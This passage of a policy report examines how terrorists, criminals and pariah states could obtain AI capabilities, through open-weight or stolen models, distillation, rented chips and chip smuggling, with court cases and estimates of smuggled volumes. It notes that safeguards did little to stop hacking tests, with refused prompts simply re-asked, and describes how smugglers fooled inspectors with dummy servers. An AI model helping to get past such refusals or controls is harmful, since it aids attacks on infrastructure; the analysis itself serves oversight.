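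Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, has a similar worry about drones. He thinks a drone running an open-weight model could already distinguish vehicles by size or people by their clothing. Most armies would want more accuracy, but a group willing to kill civilians at random might not. Fishman expects attacks with such weapons within a few years. He discloses a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. He also has relevant experience from West Point, where he and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why al Qaeda was neglecting social media. By 2010, its members were adopting it in earnest. If terrorists are similarly slow to adopt AI, their record so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

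### Which abilities could disturb relations between states?

Of the things rogue actors can do with AI today, hacking is the most likely to weaken deterrence between states, because it already affects whom governments can blame. But the criminals in Anthropic's report mostly stole data and demanded money, and governments have put up with such crimes for decades. One group claimed it could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but that is still far from causing a blackout.

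A rogue actor that could shut down a power grid would be a much greater danger to relations between states. The tests of Mythos Preview suggest that a group using a similar model with few safeguards could seriously damage poorly defended infrastructure. Whether the group could defeat alert defenders is unknown.

A biological weapon could do more harm than any of these attacks, but there is little evidence that AI has enabled a small group to build one. Many terrorist groups would also hesitate to use one. CSIS points out that even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. Cults and people who want society to collapse have less reason to hold back. Governments still can't safely wait for conclusive evidence, because defences take so long to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software companies may have needed only a few weeks' warning to fix the flaws Mythos found,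 while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer.

Better-planned shootings and bombings rarely affect deterrence between great powers, but they can bring neighbours close to war if one suspects the other of sponsoring the attackers. India massed troops on its border with Pakistan after gunmen attacked its parliament in 2001, for example. Those gunmen didn't need AI, and the crisis depended more on whom India blamed than on how sophisticated the attack was.

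AI mostly strengthens abilities that pariah states already have. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces. Better targeting could make an Iranian missile attack more dangerous without making it harder to trace.

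## Does a rogue actor need smuggled chips, stolen weights or neither?

The criminals who used Claude to steal data needed neither smuggled chips nor stolen weights, because they could get accounts on a service Anthropic sells to the public. Rogue actors can also train a model, steal one, download an open-weight one, train a weak model on a stronger one's answers, or rent the chips they lack. Smuggling matters most for training, which hardly any rogue actor could attempt. Theft matters more, but open-weight models now catch up with the frontier within months, and anyone can then download much of what a thief gained for free.

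### Training a model

Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that Grok 4, a frontier model of July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train. For illustration, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and that training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is then

(5 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

If we also assume that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $700 million, not counting researchers' pay or failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year.

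A pariah state might get the money by stealing cryptocurrency, but it would still have to obtain 145,000 chips that the United States tries to keep from it. It would also need about 200 megawatts of electricity to run them, assuming each chip and its cooling take 1.4 kilowatts. Chip controls are a serious and growing obstacle for such a state. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year.

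Training a model slightly behind the frontier can take far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. On the same assumptions, that would take about 1,700 chips running for 100 days and cost $8 million. A rich cult could perhaps pay for this, though it would struggle to hire the people needed. It would also have little reason to try, because Moonshot lets anyone download the finished model.

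### Running a stolen model

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to train it, and using a model takes very little computation compared with training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter (a number in its weights) to write one token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token therefore needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, and the computation that trained the frontier model above would be enough to write 250 trillion tokens.

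The thief's main hardware problem is memory, since the chips have to hold all the weights at once. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so the model just fits, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Training took about 18,000 times as many chips as this server has. At $2 per chip per hour, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

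Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a later and larger Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill three of these servers. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. Either way, the thief needs a few dozen chips at most.

No plausible limit on smuggling could keep a determined group from getting a few chips. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls export controls useless for preventing anyone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (GPUs are the usual type of AI chip). She thinks they could much more realistically limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

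Chips still limit how much a thief can do with the model. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at once. If one server could run 20 copies, 10,000 would take 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. They would take more if the copies had to work much faster than people. A gang attacking one company could manage with a single server, but a state that wanted to automate its weapons research would need more.

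The break-in is therefore the hard part of this route. It takes skilled hackers or an insider, and only the developer's security can prevent it. Developers of closed models don't publish the software needed to run them, but a team that could steal the weights could probably steal or write that software too. If the thief leaks the weights, groups that couldn't have broken in can get them for free.

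### Downloading an open-weight model

An open-weight model gives a rogue actor the same freedom as a stolen one, so the value of theft depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Using an index that combines many tests of general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated about three months, so the gap isn't steadily closing.

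The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026.

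These figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

How far Kimi K3 trails the best American models depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart,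 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found K3 well behind at hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, the best models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

Even so, K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Epoch AI gives the example of the Firefox browser, whose makers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 worked out from the fixes how to attack browsers that didn't have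 them yet, for roughly $1,000 per release.

Running these models is cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also made less progress. Safeguards did little to hinder the attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, and AISI asked it again. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

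The decision to release an open-weight model is the last chance to control who can use it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Companies may choose to release less. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta kept changing its mind. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, stolen models would stay valuable for much longer.

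### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular earlier model gets cheaper. Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Terrorism is a problem of fixed capability, because a model that could help with such an attack will be just as dangerous in three years, when it is far behind the frontier.

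Epoch AI's figures show how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability can fall. Kimi K2.5, released about six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on the general index with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training computation. That comparison is extreme, because the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a fairer comparison, although its estimate is also speculative. K2.5 came within two points of it with about one eleventh of the computation.

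Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives about the same range. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold. Epoch AI no longer considers its earlier estimate, of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, to be good evidence.

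The price of using AI for real work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably can't act competently on their own. The trend is still fast enough to matter for a group with one computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

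Controls on chips and weights can therefore delay a rogue actor's access to a capability, but not prevent it indefinitely. Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare defences.

### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities through its public service, without seeing the weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

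Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million responses, with MiniMax obtaining over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations.

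Later accusations have been more contested. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that he had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

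Distillation probably helps a lot, but it doesn't replace a large supply of chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold. It helps more with a narrow skill than with general ability, and small models retain less. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell only from 97 to 84 per cent on a mathematics test, but from 72 to 34 per cent on difficult science questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does badly on the hardest hacking tasks.

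A criminal group could afford distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 would take around 4 billion tokens of data, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. The group would also need an open-weight model to train, a few servers and someone who knew how to do it. But safeguards are meant to block the answers that a group planning a biological attack would want to copy. Hacking skills are easier to extract, because many of the requests look like ordinary programming. Most groups would do better to download a model that a company has already improved by distillation. Anthropic warns that releasing distilled models openly would spread their capabilities beyond any government's control.

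Developers try to detect distillation so they can block it. OpenAI looks for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose giving suspected distillers answers that are still mostly correct but written in a style that makes them worse training material. Other customers would get normal answers, and the distillers might not notice the difference. The method should make copying harder, but the company must first identify the distillers. That is more difficult when a reseller mixes their requests with those of unrelated customers, as Anthropic says one network did.

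### Renting chips and misusing a service

A group that has a model but no chips can rent them from a cloud company. The company would notice an unknown customer asking for 145,000 chips, but an order for eight wouldn't stand out. A small group therefore doesn't need smuggled chips, and its only real obstacle is whatever checks the company makes on its customers. Epoch AI also lists renting, alongside smuggling, as a way for Chinese developers to get more compute.

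A rogue actor who misuses a commercial AI service needs no chips and gets access to better models than anyone can download. But the company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. It can also keep its most dangerous model off the market, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview. Resellers weaken these controls, since a banned user can return through someone else's account. Monitoring is also likely to work better against a hacking campaign run by AI agents, which generates a lot of traffic, than against someone with a few questions about a virus, who generates almost none. In the second case, the company has to rely on the model's refusals.

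### How smuggled chips could reach rogue actors indirectly

Smuggled chips may help rogue actors most indirectly, through models that others train and release. If Chinese companies train better models on smuggled chips and then publish the weights, a terrorist group can benefit without smuggling any chips itself. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Stopping smuggling to China could therefore delay the point at which rogue actors can download models with a given capability.

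The extra time might be short. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet the best open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. But Epoch AI expects the American advantage in chips to grow in the near term, which it thinks could widen the gap in capabilities.

The table compares the routes for three types of rogue actor. It also includes China, a rival power with very different needs.

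| | Terrorist group or cult | Criminal hacking group | Pariah state | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | No | No | Only with a huge supply of chips and experts | Yes, but limited by chips |
| Steal weights | Only with an insider's help | Possible if security is weak | Possible | Possible |
| Download an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it makes most of the best ones |
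| Distil a closed model | Rarely worth the trouble | Possible for narrow skills | Possible for narrow skills | Yes, on a large scale |
| Rent chips | A few | Enough to run several models | Some, through front companies | Yes, through foreign data centres |
| Misuse a commercial service | Yes, until refused or banned | Yes, until refused or banned | Yes, through false accounts | Yes, through resellers |
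| Are smuggled chips the bottleneck? | No | No | Yes, for training or for running thousands of copies | Partly, since it also makes and rents chips |
| Is theft the bottleneck? | Only for abilities that open models lack | Yes, for the newest hacking abilities without safeguards | Yes, for the newest abilities without safeguards | No, though theft would help it catch up |

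## How are AI chips smuggled, and who receives them?

A pariah state would need well over 100,000 advanced chips to train a frontier model. Smugglers have probably taken several times that many into China. They mostly use diversion, moving legally sold chips to buyers or countries barred from having them. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024.

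### How diversion works

Smugglers usually order chips openly, in the name of a company allowed to buy them and for delivery to a country allowed to receive them, so they rarely need to steal chips or hide them from American customs officers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of buyer. One is a shell company that buys a fairly small number of chips from resellers and re-exports them. The other is a working cloud company that orders large numbers directly from manufacturers, keeps some for its own data centres and sends the rest to China. Its orders look normal because cloud companies have legitimate uses for thousands of chips.

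The chips then go to a third country, usually in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Shipments to either country didn't need a licence at the time, so the papers seemed valid when the goods left the United States. But they misstated the end user, meaning whoever would finally run the chips.

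Smugglers disguise the goods before the last leg of the trip. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. Chinese sellers have told journalists that they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

Allen cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment, so they would have something to show the inspector.

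Once the chips are in China, selling them is legal, so sellers have little need to hide. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States restricts. In the listings for complete servers where sellers stated their stock, they claimed to have an average of about 1,200 chips per listing.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

The largest prosecution concerns servers that Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a broker and "fixer". On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. Sun has pleaded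 guilty, but the case against the others has not gone to trial, and what follows is the prosecutors' account.

The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, the month in which Washington tightened its rules. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, it worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use.
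2. Company-1 and the defendants wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, where other brokers had found customers.

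Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors don't say exactly how much of this reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

Company-1 then had to account for servers that it no longer had. The defendants allegedly filled its warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers there. The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say that Sun then posed as an assistant at Company-1's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not detect dummies like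 these, so inspectors would have to switch the machines on.

The December indictment links Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to chip smuggling. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, writes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially done so. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that Shao used his companies as a front to conceal that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao also allegedly paid for the servers and arranged their shipment.

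Super Micro's compliance staff stopped dealing with Megaspeed in late February 2025, but Megaspeed could allegedly still buy servers through others. In messages that prosecutors rely on, summarised in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Even after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June, Liaw allegedly urged Shao in July to order 256 more servers quickly.

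Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Reporters could not reach Chang's lawyer in October, and Inquisitr says it is unclear whether Shao has one. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to EconoTimes.

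Prosecutors have not charged any of the three companies. *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" who got around its compliance process. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful and that it had procedures for following American export rules. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress a week before the indictment that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. He also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer". *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

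### Other prosecutions

Federal prosecutors brought at least four smaller cases between November 2025 and October 2026. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes three of them, and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (MCAC, 2026) describes the one that involves only Thailand.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A company with a real-estate name exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips, plus 50 H200s that agents stopped |
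| Hao Global, Texas | A shell company bought chips in the United States and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" | $160 million in chips, including attempts |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Three people tried to buy chips from a Californian company and send them through Thailand | Millions of dollars |
| Earthmade Computer, California | A reseller shipped servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China | $300 million in servers |

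EconoTimes reviewed five federal cases, including Super Micro's, which had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Singapore also arrested three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### How many chips?

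Prosecutors know only about the schemes that someone noticed, so analysts have tried to estimate total smuggling. All the main estimates use Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, has a computer calculate the total many thousands of times with values picked at random from those ranges, and reports the spread of the results.

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 per cent.

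Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and approaches the total from both ends. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Newer chips count for more than one. The first method starts with publicly alleged diversions and can be simplified as

total smuggled = (alleged amount × share that really reached China) / share of smuggling detected

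Estimates of how many chips are smuggled to China depend heavily on what share of the smuggling is detected. If publicly known diversions delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 1.5 million at a detected share of 10 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this share, though a note to the same report gives 10 to 60. Its central guess of 25 per cent is partly based on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite unlike chip smuggling.

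Epoch AI's second method starts from sales within the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

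ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an estimate between the other two. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with the range that each analyst thinks is 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | Chips (range) | H100-equivalents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
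| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its market method from CNAS. Epoch AI also used several of the same news reports on both sides of its calculation.

Epoch AI's first method also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up roughly nine tenths of the approximately 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure comes from an inventory gap. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. When Epoch AI published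 the estimate in April, it thought Megaspeed had no part in the Super Micro scheme. According to the December indictment, Megaspeed was involved, so the two figures may count some of the same servers twice, or the indictment may describe servers that neither figure includes.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia but not in China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording different countries of origin, and not every server contains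 restricted chips.

Smugglers have therefore very likely moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, but nobody knows whether the number is closer to two hundred thousand or a million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice that was generally legal when Epoch AI published its estimate.

### Who receives the chips?

Court papers identify sellers and middlemen much better than final users. The buyers that journalists and prosecutors have described are mostly Chinese companies, including AI start-ups and an electrical appliance company that ordered servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million. CNAS found public information on the hardware behind 22 notable models developed only in China, and just two had used Chinese chips. Some of the other 20 were probably trained on legally bought chips, but the figure shows why demand for foreign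 chips is so high.

Some recipients allegedly have military connections. Prosecutors say that the customers in the Super Micro case included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Such ties don't show how anyone used the chips, because a conglomerate may have many civilian businesses. Oreskovic cites a New York Times report, based on American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies American claims that Megaspeed's former head had links to its intelligence services.

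Prosecutors in the cases described here do not allege that chips went to a terrorist group, a criminal gang, North Korea, Iran or Russia. CNAS cites a 2023 Nikkei Asia investigation into how American-made chips were reaching Russia despite sanctions. Its title refers to chips in general, most of which are not AI chips, but the investigation suggests that a sanctioned country can find middlemen.

The known cases are a poor guide to small purchases by buyers outside China, because investigators and journalists have concentrated on China and the estimates of volume count only chips that went there. One server with eight chips, enough to run a large stolen or open-weight model, would be about 1/58,000 of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. At the price the appliance company paid, the server would cost about $400,000, nearly three times as much as renting one for a year, so most criminal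 groups would have little reason to buy one.

A pariah state that wanted to train a frontier model would be much easier to notice. It would need about as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to the entire Super Micro scheme. That scheme allegedly took about two years and the help of one of the manufacturer's co-founders. An operation of this size would involve many people who could make mistakes or talk to the police. Even so, the authorities could discover it too late. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China.

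For now, chip smuggling matters mainly to the competition between the United States and China. It gives Chinese developers computing power that Washington meant to deny them. It also makes that power harder to measure, and the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. This uncertainty adds to the observability problem Arnold raised about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for stopping smuggling partly to keep chips from rogue actors. The evidence supports this more as a precaution than as a response to something already happening. The smuggling methods depend little on the buyer being Chinese, and Iran could use a front company, a false end user and a warehouse of dummies just as well. A North Korean agent might not even need to deceive an American manufacturer, because the Chinese resale market already offers smuggled chips in lots of a few dozen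 to a few hundred.

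## Which measures would stop chip smuggling?

Smugglers have to deceive people about who will use the chips, where the chips are, and sometimes whether the machines in a warehouse are real. Each measure makes at least one of these deceptions harder. How much that helps depends on the size of the order. A pariah state would need about 145,000 chips to train a frontier model, while a small group could run a stolen or downloaded model on a single server with eight chips.

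### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chip exports need a licence. When one is needed, the exporter tells BIS who will receive the chips and why, and BIS can refuse the licence or set conditions. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain sales to China only if shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American users. The buyer must also screen its own customers, so that no unauthorised company uses the chips remotely.

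Since November 2023, selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China has required a licence, even if the chips go to its offices in other countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters of this in May. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no declared Chinese owner could generally buy the chips without a licence, so no official had to review the order before it shipped, even if the company had lied about who would use them.

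A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, according to a law firm's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The commerce secretary chose these five countries because he found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would be diverted (Derek Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect without the usual prior consultation, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

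Shipments to qualifying recipients don't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report them. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Bangkok more easily than a Thai competitor can. American courts can reach an American parent company, which partly justifies the distinction. But the Florida and Texas companies in the smuggling prosecutions were also American, at least on paper. The exemption will be safe only if BIS checks who really controls the recipient.

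If the rule had existed in 2024, Super Micro would probably have needed licences for the $2.5 billion worth of servers it sold to a Southeast Asian company. Officials could have asked why that company needed so many, or made inspections a condition of approval. But they might have believed the same false documents that allegedly fooled Super Micro's compliance staff.

Smugglers can also move to countries where they don't need a licence. One of the alleged Megaspeed orders went through a company in Japan, which isn't among the five countries where they do. Moving takes time and new partners, so the rule should still slow large schemes. But someone who wants one server can buy it second-hand from a dealer who never asks for a licence.

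### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The November rule restricts this indirectly. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any country if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

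The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese developer renting 760 H100s could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 220 days, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 1,700 chips for 100 days. A frontier run would take about 190 times as many chips as the threshold allows. Splitting the run among 190 data centres wouldn't be easy, because the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one.

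Eight chips are about 1 per cent of the threshold, so a criminal group could rent that many without affecting anyone's need for a licence. The group probably wouldn't have its headquarters in an embargoed country anyway. Against small groups, the cloud company's own customer checks matter far more than this rule.

The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the rule about whether past rentals were legal "significant but contestable", so companies may challenge them.

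BIS (2026) says this measure is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing limits on shipments. Its weak point is that it relies on what the exporter knows. A front company can hide its owners, and a customer that rents a cluster in Thailand can let somebody else use it.

### Records of who owns each chip

A licence covers one transaction, but chips often change hands several times. A register would record every chip's serial number, location and owner, and each seller would have to report a resale before delivering the chips.

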